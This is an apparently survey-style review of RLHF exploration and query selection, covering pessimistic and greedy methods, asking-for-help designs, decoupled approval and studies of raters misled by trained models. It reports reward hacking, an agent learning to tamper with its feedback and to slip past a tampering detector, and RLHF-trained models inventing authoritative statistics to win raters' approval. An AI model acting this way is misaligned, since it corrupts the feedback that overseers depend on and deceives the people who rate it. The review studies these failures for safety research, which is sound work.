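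Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* that pessimism is close to the best possible method at every penalty strength, in a simple setting with a finite list of answers and observed rewards. Their bound depends on a coverage ratio, which measures how well the data cover the best policy, and has no separate factor of exp(η). The ratio can be as large as exp(η), but only if the best answers are very rare. If the starting model gives the best answer 10% of the time, the ratio is at most 10, even when exp(η) is 22,026. The greedy bound includes the factor of exp(η) whether or not the best answers are rare.

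### Other penalties and an easier goal

The limit on the probability ratio is a property of the usual KL penalty. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, study a wider family of penalties, all calculated from the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the starting model's. They return to deliberate exploration, with two methods. The first adds an uncertainty bonus and achieves logarithmic regret. The second uses the best policy's sensitivity to small changes in reward instead of calculating uncertainty, and its loss after T rounds shrinks as 1/T.

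Their regret bound for the optimistic method includes a constant that is 1 under the usual KL penalty. Under forward KL, which averages over the starting model's answers, the constant is the largest probability ratio that any candidate policy can have, and this can be very large. Suppose η is 2 and the starting model gives the only good answer once in 10,000 samples. The best policy under the usual penalty gives that answer at most 7.4 times as often. The best policy under forward KL gives it about half the time, or 5,000 times as often. The greedy argument therefore doesn't carry over to forward KL. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) uses pessimism to prove its guarantee for fixed data.

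Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that even logarithmic regret understates how well greedy choice works. Standard regret counts every difference between the learned policy and the best one, but a developer may only need the reward model to rank the best answer first. Kang proves that, by this easier standard, the greedy learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. With fixed data from the starting model, the number of comparisons needed to keep the loss below ε grows with log(1/ε). Cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.001 then takes about three times as many comparisons, whereas growth with 1/ε would require 100 times as many.

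The proof requires the best answer to score higher than all others by a fixed margin under every candidate reward function. Once the reward model is accurate enough to rank that answer first, its remaining errors don't affect which answer is chosen. The margin is a strong assumption for language, where a small change of wording often produces an equally good answer. Kang also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates. If it isn't, always choosing the top-ranked answer could be a bad idea, because an error may have put that answer first.

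### Uncertain queries with greedy deployment

A developer could also keep the query rule and drop pessimism. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) do this in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, and their theory doesn't rely on a KL penalty. Their method, APO, searches all prompts and pairs of answers for the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain, then sends that pair to a rater.

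APO then deploys the answer with the highest estimated reward, using the average of all its estimates. Das and colleagues prove that its loss on the worst prompt shrinks as 1/√T. Pessimism is unnecessary because the queries keep reducing the largest remaining uncertainty until the mean and the lower bound lead to nearly the same choices. As in dual active learning, this works only if the pool of queries covers everything the policy will face.

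Das and colleagues also show how greedy deployment can fail if a learner picks its prompts at random. In their example, all prompts but one provide the same information, and the right answer to the remaining prompt depends partly on something else. With 10,000 prompts and 500 comparisons, the learner has at least a 90% chance of never seeing the unusual prompt and choosing the wrong answer to it. That answer is 9.2 points worse than the right one, but the average loss over all prompts is less than 0.001 points. The failure therefore matters only to a developer who cares about the worst case.

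Das and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and Gemma-2B to act as an assistant, and APO did better than random selection in both cases. These results support the query rule, but they don't show whether pessimism would have helped, because the experiments didn't compare greedy with pessimistic deployment.

### Fresh labels over several rounds

Developers often combine greedy choice with ordinary samples from the latest policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how far this prevents reward hacking. They ran four rounds, each with these steps:

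1. The current policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. A simulated rater picks the better answer in each pair.
3. A new reward model learns from the comparisons.
4. The policy trains against that reward model for 6,000 steps.

The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A stronger reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for people, both supplying the labels and measuring the quality of the policy's answers.

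In the first round, quality collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting model, at a KL distance of about 200. When the policy restarted from the original model in each round, the collapse no longer occurred by the fourth round. A reward model trained on just the latest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse, so the improvement wasn't only due to having more labels, though pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

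When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy instead of restarting it, the policy did not recover from early reward hacking, even with a newer reward model. Its answers had become less varied, so later training had few alternatives to reinforce.

They also tried a form of pessimism, scoring each answer by the lowest reward that any round's reward model gave it. With the larger reward models, this had come close to the results of pooling all the comparisons by the fourth round, but did not beat them. Pooling the comparisons was therefore at least as effective as this kind of pessimism, and required only one reward model during policy training.

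These results show that fresh labels can reduce reward hacking without either rule, but they don't confirm the greedy-sampling theorem. The KL weight β was 0.0001, so η was 10,000, which made the theorem's limit on the probability ratio far too large to matter. The simulated rater also judged every answer by the same standard that Wolf and colleagues used to measure quality, so it could never be misled.

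## Can a learner explore by asking people before it acts?

In robot control, the exploring policy in optimistic actor-critic has to try a movement to learn whether it is bad. A more careful learner would show a person a simulated video of the movement and learn from the person's judgment, without making the movement.

*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives two examples of what a learner should not have to try: driving a mobile robot into a ditch and writing an embarrassing email to one's boss. A person can recognise either mistake from a video or a draft. But the learner doesn't know at the start which situations are unsafe, so it has to find the right ones to ask about.

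Between 2019 and 2025, researchers developed several designs in which a learner asks for guidance before it acts. In some, it asks a person to judge a proposed behaviour. In others, it asks a mentor, which can be a person or a trusted policy, to choose the action.

### ReQueST: inventing behaviour for people to label

In December 2019, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization. It has four steps:

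1. A world model learns from recorded behaviour to predict what happens after each action.
2. The system uses the world model to invent a short sequence of states and actions that people should find worth labelling.
3. A person labels the sequence with rewards, and an ensemble of reward models learns from the labels.
4. After many such queries, an agent uses the learned reward to choose its actions in the real environment.

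The second step searches for the sequence τ that maximises

query objective(τ) + λ · log p(τ),

where p(τ) is the probability of the sequence under the world model. The weight λ determines how realistic the invented behaviour has to be. ReQueST uses four query objectives:

| The search looks for | Behaviour it tends to produce | What a label can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The highest predicted reward | What the agent would try to do if deployed now | Bad behaviour that the model scores highly |
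| The lowest predicted reward | What the model considers worst | Unsafe states, or good behaviour that the model scores too low |
| The most disagreement in the ensemble | Behaviour that the members score differently | Which members are wrong |
| The most novelty | Behaviour unlike anything labelled so far | Rewards in regions without data |

Searching for disagreement is the information-seeking rule described earlier, while searching for the highest predicted reward is greedy choice used as a query rule. Greedy querying can find errors that uncertainty does not reveal. Suppose every member of an ensemble gives a racing car about 9 points for circling one checkpoint, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across members, and about 7 points for a proper lap, with a standard deviation of 1. Circling is really worth 1 point. A learner that queries where the members disagree most will ask about the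 lap. If it deploys pessimistically, it will choose circling, because one standard deviation below the mean is 8.9 for circling and 6 for the lap. A learner that queries the highest predicted reward will show a person the circling car, and the person's label will correct the score.

Such queries reveal reward hacking before deployment because they come from searching the world model for high-reward behavior, as the agent itself would. The search can miss exploits that the world model cannot represent. It also doesn't help if the person approves of an exploit, since their label then reinforces the error in the learned reward.

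Reddy and colleagues measured the effect by counting false positives, which are bad states that the reward model scores as good. Reward-maximizing queries reduced false positives. Labels on invented behaviour also taught the reward model to detect unsafe states. The two tasks, two-dimensional navigation and a car-racing game, were simple, and a program that knew the true rewards replaced the person.

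The world model also needs data, and in these tests it learned from random behaviour, which may enter unsafe states. Rahtz and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced both the random behaviour and the simulated user with people. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional environment safely, and the world model learned from their recordings. People then spent 10 hours on reward sketches, curves that show how well things are going at each moment of a video.

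The resulting agent could collect objects competently, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts than training with a traditional reinforcement learning algorithm. Nearly all the unsafe acts that remained were mistakes by the contractors. Asking before acting therefore worked with real people, but each hour of judging required 16 hours of careful exploration by someone else.

### Decoupled approval: asking about a different action

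A person's judgment is useful only if it reaches the learner unaltered. An assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are could learn to be more helpful, or it could learn to change the user's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce the problem of tampering, where an agent influences the process that produces its feedback.

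In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent gets feedback on the action it has just taken, so an action that corrupts the feedback is also reinforced by it. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It takes one, a, and asks a person about the other, k. The person's feedback makes only k more or less likely.

Suppose the agent can either work, which the person values at 1, or tamper, which the person values at 0 but which adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. The learner would then observe:

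| Action carried out | Feedback if the query is about working | Feedback if the query is about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 11 | 10 |

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action being evaluated is always the one the agent takes, so working earns 1, tampering earns 10, and the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval and a policy that works half the time and tampers half the time, queries about working earn 6 on average and queries about tampering earn 5. The corruption raises both averages by the same amount, so working is still ahead by 1.

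The general argument takes a few lines. Let δ(k) be the person's true approval of k, and c(a) the amount that the executed action adds to the feedback. A standard learning rule, the policy gradient, multiplies the observed feedback by g(k) = ∇ log π(k), the direction that makes k more likely. The average update is

E[(δ(k) + c(a)) · g(k)] = E[δ(k) · g(k)] + E[c(a) · g(k)].

Because a and k are independent, the last term equals E[c(a)] · E[g(k)]. The second factor is always zero, since

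E[g(k)] = Σ π(k) · ∇π(k) / π(k) = ∇ Σ π(k) = ∇ 1 = 0.

The incentive to tamper cancels out, though only on average, leaving the update that the agent would have received from uncorrupted feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a and k are the same action, so the last term does not split, and it pushes the policy towards actions that add a lot to the feedback. Even with the cancellation, a single update can still reinforce tampering, and large corruptions make learning noisier.

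Uesato and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional game in which an agent collects apples. The game stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. The approval came from a network that was trained with access to the true rewards and was not designed to penalise tampering.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
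| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the executed action | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

An agent whose feedback was out of reach had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate probably reflects accidents. Decoupled approval matched that rate, but decoupling accounts for only the last 12 percentage points of the improvement. Most of the rest seems to come from asking for approval of each action as a whole and maximising that approval one step at a time, which removes any reason to prepare for future tampering. In a second version with a different learning rule, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

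A check on the feedback may not be enough. The detector caught every tampering episode of an agent that had trained without it, but an agent that trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and got past it in 46% of episodes. This is another case of reward hacking, in which the agent exploits the detector instead of the reward model.

The proof assumes that approval is accurate and that the corruption is the same whichever action the query is about. Uesato and colleagues consider the second assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which improve the feedback specifically on themselves. If tampering in the example adds 10 only to queries about tampering, the feedback on those queries averages 10p, where p is the probability that the agent tampers, while the feedback on queries about working is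 always 1. Tampering then becomes less likely if p is below 10% and reinforces itself if p is above 10%. This fits their suggestion that decoupling may still work if such actions are rare enough to begin with.

### A pessimist with a mentor

In both ReQueST and decoupled approval, a person judges something the system proposes. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) sometimes lets a mentor decide instead. This agent is theoretical, and its pessimism covers the whole environment, not only the reward.

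The agent starts with a very large collection of world-models and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each one. At each step it selects the most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold β, for example 95%. It then looks for the policy with the best worst case across the selected models. The selected set is similar to Zhu and colleagues' set of plausible reward weights, but the worst case here includes unforeseen events as well as low rewards.

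Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it needs another source of information. At every step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their plausibility, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's best worst-case value is zero. This way of drawing models is Thompson sampling, which SEA also uses to choose queries. The agent therefore explores through its decisions to ask the mentor, while remaining pessimistic when it chooses actions itself.

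Cohen and Hutter prove three guarantees, assuming that the true world and the mentor's true policy are both in the collection:

- In the long run, the agent collects at least as much reward as the mentor would.
- The probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero.
- For any event that has never happened, and that is not too complex to recognise by computation, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it.

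The third guarantee covers disasters that nobody has thought to define. For any such event, the collection contains a world-model that is identical to the true one until the event happens and gives zero reward from then on. No observation before the event can distinguish the two, so this model's plausibility stays at a fixed fraction c of the true model's. If β is high enough for the agent to keep considering this model, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent prefers another action or defers.

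The probability that the guarantee holds is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the plausibility that the agent gives the true world-model at the start. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 99.99999%. A period in which the mentor makes all the decisions could raise w and lower this requirement.

The agent avoids every unprecedented event in the class, including harmless and useful ones. It can still do better than its mentor by using familiar actions. In one example, a mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

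The design isn't practical because updating and comparing so many world-models is intractable unless the collection is very simple. The guarantees about reward and deferral hold only in the limit, with no indication of how long the agent will need its mentor. Cohen and Hutter offer the design as an ideal that workable systems could approximate.

### When can requests for help become rare?

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when a learner can become both safe and independent, and gives rates instead of results that hold only in the limit. In each round the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over all rounds. A low average risk is not enough,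 because a learner that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

Without further assumptions, the problem has no solution. Suppose situations lie along a line divided into 1,000 sections, each with its own right action, and asking in one section reveals nothing about the others. The wrong action carries a small risk of catastrophe, on average 1 in 4,000. A learner that asks only 100 times must guess in at least 900 sections, and it guesses wrong about half the time. Over a million rounds, the expected number of catastrophes is more than 100, so the learner is almost certain to cause at least one, while the mentor would cause none.

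This learner could have asked once in every section. But whenever the number of requests grows more slowly than the number of rounds, there is a problem with more sections than requests but far fewer sections than rounds. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner therefore either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

Two assumptions remove the difficulty. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a learnable class. In the simplest case, this means that a learner told the right action after every prediction would make at most a fixed number of mistakes, however long it continued. The other is local generalization, which says that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

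|safety of the right action in x − safety in x of the action the mentor chose in x′| ≤ L · distance(x, x′).

The learner keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following, and lowers the weights of those that don't match the mentor's answers. It picks an action according to these weights, and takes it if the mentor has chosen that action in a similar situation. Otherwise, it asks the mentor what to do. It also asks at random now and then, to keep learning.

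Learnability limits how many mistakes the learner makes, and the check limits how much harm each mistake can do. As the number of rounds grows, the total additional risk compared with the mentor therefore goes to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help. Both rules rely on uncertainty, since the learner has reason to ask for help instead of acting when a situation is unfamiliar.

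A learner can survive and still do badly, and its actions can also determine which situations it faces next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called Heaven or Hell. One untried action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. Many older guarantees compare the learner with the best it could still do from its current situation, so a learner in Hell counts as a success. The 2025 paper compares the learner's performance over the whole run with the mentor's, so a wrong first action counts as an almost complete failure.

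The proof uses the learner's total additional risk of an irreparable mistake, R, to bound the reward it loses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner loses at most (T + 1) · R over T steps, because one mistake can affect every later step. With a learnable mentor and local generalization, R shrinks toward zero as T grows, so the average loss per step does too. The learner needs no resets and no prior knowledge of which actions are safe.

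The rate is very slow. If n numbers describe a situation, the random requests alone take up a share T^(−1/(2n+2)) of all steps:

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a random request in a run of 1 million | Length of run needed for a share of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² steps |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² steps |

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Besides its slow rate, it needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and nobody has a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs for neural networks. They expect an initial set of recorded examples to help a great deal, because the learner would no longer have to ask about every kind of situation. The guarantees are also relative to the mentor, so a learner that matches an unsafe mentor is unsafe too.

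### When reading the answer is the action

These designs assume that the person gives a good answer and that the question does no harm. The first assumption is easier to meet when the person demonstrates what to do than when they judge what the learner might do. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never carry it out. Similarly, a person rating a language model's output might approve a persuasive but wrong proof that they would never have written. Asking them to write the proof instead avoids this risk.

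Demonstrations avoid that problem but give up the main advantage of RLHF, which is that people can often judge an answer they could not produce. For work beyond the mentor's ability, the system has to propose something and a person has to evaluate it. People evaluate some answers wrongly, and none of the proofs above covers a person whose errors favour the behaviour in question.

Whether asking a person about a behaviour does harm depends on how the behaviour takes effect. Showing someone a video of a robot in a ditch damages nothing. Some text is equally safe to inspect, such as the email to the boss before the system sends it, or a program before anybody runs it. As with the robot, a developer can have a person review the draft before it takes effect.

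But an answer written for a reader takes effect as soon as someone reads it. Flattery, a manipulative argument or a distressing story can affect a rater in the same way as a user, so showing the answer to a rater already exposes one person to its effects. Asking paid raters is still safer than deploying in some ways. A rater who reads dangerous advice about someone else's illness is unlikely to follow it, and the developer can warn raters and limit what each of them sees. A system that learns from its live users loses much of this protection, because the person who judges the advice may be the one who needed it.

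An answer's effect on its reader can also change the feedback the learner gets. If a pleasant answer makes a rater more generous towards every answer, comparisons are largely unaffected, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. But if an answer persuades the rater of a false claim, the rater may prefer that answer and later ones that repeat the claim. This is the self-aggrandizing case, in which the corruption of the feedback depends on what the query is about.

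Decoupled approval cannot remove that effect, because it relies on the person evaluating k without experiencing it, and a rater has to read an answer to evaluate it. The corruption therefore becomes c(k) instead of c(a). The term E[c(k) · g(k)] no longer splits into two factors, so training again favours answers that influence their own ratings.

Uesato and colleagues cite a design that restores the separation for text. In counterfactual oracles, which Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed in 2017 for question-answering systems, each answer either goes to a person or provides training feedback, but never both. This requires a program that can score answers that people haven't read, for example by comparing a forecast with the later outcome, so it doesn't work when the score is a person's opinion of the answer.

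## Do exploratory queries mislead the raters who answer them?

Flattery or invented evidence in an answer can sway raters, and a query rule could make this worse by selecting the answers most likely to sway them. The rule could also help, because raters can only correct an overrated answer if they see it.

### How many misleading answers would raters see?

Nobody knows what share of a policy's answers are misleading, but suppose for illustration that it is 1%. Two random answers then include at least one misleading answer with probability 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. Sixteen random answers, the number that the Google DeepMind system searched for each query, include at least one with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. In 1,000 comparisons, a rule that always picked a misleading answer when it found one would show raters about 149 of them, whereas passive exploration would show about 20.

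| Share of answers that mislead | Random pair includes one | Sixteen samples include one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 7.9 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 14.9% | 7.5 |
| 10% | 19% | 81% | 4.3 |
| 30% | 51% | 99.7% | 2.0 |

The third column is an upper bound. A rule whose choices are unrelated to what makes an answer misleading will show misleading answers only as often as a random pair does, however many samples it searches. If 1% of samples are misleading, a rule that picks misleading answers half the time they are available would include one in about 7% of comparisons. The bound applies only to rules that choose among ordinary samples. A bonus such as XPO's changes what the policy produces, so it could raise the share of samples that are misleading.

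The choice of rule matters most while misleading answers are rare, because once a policy gives them often, raters see many of them under passive exploration too.

### Which query rules would pick them?

An optimistic rule favours answers that raters overrate, because the reward model learns from their judgments. Suppose the true quality of the answers and the undeserved part of their appeal vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. Of sixteen answers, the one raters would like best has, on average, 1.25 points more quality and 1.25 points more undeserved appeal than a typical answer. An optimistic rule with accurate predictions would show raters that answer. Greedy choice would too, so the problem comes from selecting answers for approval rather than from exploration itself.

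An information-seeking rule selects pairs whose winner the ensemble cannot predict, whether or not raters like the answers. A trick that reliably works on raters soon becomes predictable. In the running example, suppose B is misleading and persuaded raters' votes bring its estimate to 7.5 ± 0.5. Its upper bound is then 8, well above A's 6.5, so an optimistic rule keeps showing it. But the ensemble now gives B an 82% chance of beating A, with a standard deviation of only about 10 points. For C and D, the standard deviation is still 40 points, so an information-seeking rule moves on to them.

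Information-seeking can still show raters a new kind of trick, because the ensemble has no basis for predicting how they will respond. It also misses any trick that persuades exactly half the raters. The ensemble members come to agree on an even split, so the rule treats the pair as a matter of taste and drops it.

### Correcting a mistake or confirming it

Whether extra exposure does harm depends on how many raters recognize the answer as misleading. Suppose a share f of raters prefer a misleading answer to a better one. With enough votes, the Bradley-Terry formula puts the misleading answer's reward minus the better answer's at log(f / (1 − f)). The misleading answer then scores 0.85 points below the better one if f is 30%, and 0.85 points above it if f is 70%.

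More votes reduce the uncertainty in the result, whether it is right or wrong. The standard error of the measured share is about 10 percentage points with 20 votes and about 4 with 149. A rule that seeks out misleading answers therefore speeds up the correction if most raters are alert, and speeds up the mistake if they are not. A majority vote also helps only if most raters are alert. If 40% of raters fall for a trick, a panel of 25 gets it wrong 15% of the time, but if 70% fall for it, the panel gets it wrong 98% of the time. Confirming a mistake with more votes also removes the uncertainty that a pessimistic rule relies on.

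There are good reasons to think exploration usually helps. If raters never see an answer that the reward model overrates, nothing corrects its score, and users may be the first to see the answer. Informative pairs also tend to differ clearly in meaning. In the DeepMind example, one answer called a remark positive and the other called it neutral. Random samples from the same policy may share a flaw. If half of a policy's answers flatter the user, a quarter of random pairs contain two flattering answers, and the vote on such a pair provides no evidence against flattery. A rule that selects for contrast is more likely to pair a flattering answer with a plain one.

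But the rater in that experiment was a reward model whose preferences no answer could change. Two answers can also differ clearly in meaning even when it is hard to tell which is right.

### Raters' errors after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic study of this problem with people, used a task of that kind. A language model read a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose one of two answers and argued for it. Raters, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a second task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run the program and write tests for it.

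The raters were 35 experienced readers from a freelancing site and ten students who knew the programming language. They judged 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model for this task and one with a general reward model fitted to users' choices between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, which roughly imitated how raters checked programs.

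| Task and reward | Raters' errors before RLHF | Raters' errors after RLHF | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the share of answers that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely rose. With the specific reward model, raters judged answers less accurately than if they had guessed at random. The trained models invented statistics that sounded authoritative, and their arguments were less often self-contradictory. Their faulty programs were harder to read and sometimes passed every test a rater wrote.

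These figures measure the effect of optimising a policy for approval. They don't measure the effect of query selection, because Wen and colleagues drew the questions at random and used no estimate of uncertainty. They are indirectly relevant to exploration, because if training makes misleading answers common, raters will see many of them however the queries are chosen, and on some tasks most raters may believe them.

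Researchers dispute how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the question-answering task never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. During training, the policy saw only the beginning of each passage, which in 86% to 88% of cases was too little to determine the answer, so it could learn to be persuasive but not to be right.

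Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving it full passages and room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little but did not hack the reward. They did not repeat the human study or retrain on the other two settings. In the programming task, they found that training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

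One version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a response from Wen and colleagues. They argue that many developers cut long texts in the same way, and that real raters with limited time cannot check a long passage either. The second point reasonably describes raters, but it doesn't explain why the policy had so little of the passage. The human results are good evidence that people often approve of answers like these, but weak evidence that well-run RLHF produces them.

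### How firm are raters' preferences?

Even without a persuasive answer, people can lose track of what they preferred. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers in 20 comparisons each. After four of each person's choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it and asked why. Participants did not object in 91% of these 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 missed all four swaps. One participant chose an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it said that Lucifer was a planet.

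The result suggests that many of these preferences were slight, and that asking raters to explain a choice is a poor check on it. It does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the swap came after the choice, and a real labelling system would have recorded the original one. The participants also had no second answer on the page to compare, and 40% of them showed some awareness of the swaps, either by objecting to one or by describing the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. In some other trials, participants raised no objection but gave reasons that fitted their first choice.

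Wu also tested how wrong labels affect a smaller and a larger reward model, by reversing some of the labels in a public set of 160,800 comparisons. Reversing 10% at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. But its average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved once 16% of the labels were wrong. The larger model's gap halved at 33%. A developer who checks only accuracy could miss this narrowing.

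Which labels are wrong also matters. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps, the smaller model's preference changed on 23% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the smallest gaps changed it on 40%, nearly as many as the 44% changed by reversing half of all labels at random, which leaves no information. So errors on close calls are especially harmful, and a rule that selects uncertain pairs will probably select many close calls.

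*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares the ratings that the same person gave to very similar prompts in two existing datasets, both of which use a 100-point scale. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs from PRISM and 36% of the pairs from PluriHarms. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave the highest possible harm rating to one wording of a request for help in disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and the lowest to another wording.

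Random inconsistency would average out over many raters, but here the less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings, by 13 points on average. Removing them changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This does not prove that inconsistency caused the leniency. The PluriHarms comparison also rests on only seven pairs of prompts, and the prompts in some pairs actually differed in harmfulness. Ghafouri and colleagues expect judgments to be steadier where one answer is clearly better. But *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks, so inconsistency is not confined to moral questions.

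### Does active selection increase human error?

No study reviewed here compares how often people misjudge language-model answers under active and passive queries. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of labelling.

In *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task*, Hachey, Alex and Becker had two doctoral students in astrophysics mark names and technical terms in 1,000 random sentences from research abstracts. The researchers then ranked the sentences by how much two models disagreed about them, the criterion an active learner would have used to choose them. On the sentences the models disagreed about most, the students agreed with each other less and took longer per word. The correlations between student agreement and model disagreement were weak, at −0.09 to −0.15. Active selection was still worthwhile, since in a separate run with real annotators it matched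 the performance of random selection with 38.5% less text.

In *dopanim* (2024), a dataset of photographs of easily confused animals, people had also spent longer labeling the images that an uncertainty-based rule selected, by almost a second compared with random ones. Neither study settles whether selected items mislead people. Disagreement between annotators reveals an error when one makes it and the other avoids it, but a misleading answer may lead both to the same error.

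In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) simulated labelling errors to measure their effect. A simple classifier learned from up to 120 labels on three datasets (tumours, banknotes and gamma-ray telescope signals). With correct labels, choosing the most uncertain cases beat random choice on all three datasets, by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points of accuracy averaged over the run. Uy then added errors, either spread evenly or concentrated on hard cases. On the tumour data, errors concentrated on hard cases reduced the advantage more than evenly spread errors did at six of eight error rates, but this pattern did not appear on the other two datasets. At error rates up to 30%, choosing uncertain cases was never worse on average than random choice.

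Uy also compared runs with the same number of wrong labels and found no reliable sign that errors on hard cases did more damage than errors elsewhere. Wu found that they did. The difference may come from how they introduced the errors. In Uy's simulation, no label had more than a 45% chance of being wrong, so even the hardest cases were labeled correctly more often than not. Wu reversed every label in the targeted group. Active selection may therefore cope well with difficult questions on which people are unreliable, but Uy's result doesn't show whether it copes with questions that lead most people to the same wrong answer.

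### Easy questions and revealing questions

A question that is informative in theory can be useless because nobody can answer it. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast it should reach for a plate. If all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second seem equally likely to be right, a question that splits the range in half looks ideal. The robot would then ask whether its user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, and the user could not tell the difference.

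Some older methods choose the question whose answer the robot is least able to predict. Bıyık and colleagues point out that showing the user two identical movements is then a perfect question, because nothing could be harder to predict. They replace this rule with information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the user's preferences were known.

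This is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, which an ensemble measures in the same way. The second term, the noise, measures how hard the question is for the person. When the two movements are identical, this term equals the first, so the gain is zero. So the best question is one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the robot can't predict. The DeepMind query rule follows the same principle.

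In simulations of four robot tasks, choosing questions by information gain led to far fewer wrong answers than the older method and slightly fewer than choosing them at random. This is the most direct evidence that active selection need not increase error, but the simulated users followed a formula close to Bradley-Terry. They made even fewer errors when they could call two movements about equal. Bıyık and colleagues also tested real people, 15 in simulated tasks and 12 with a physical robot, but compared only the two active methods. Participants found the questions chosen by information gain easier.

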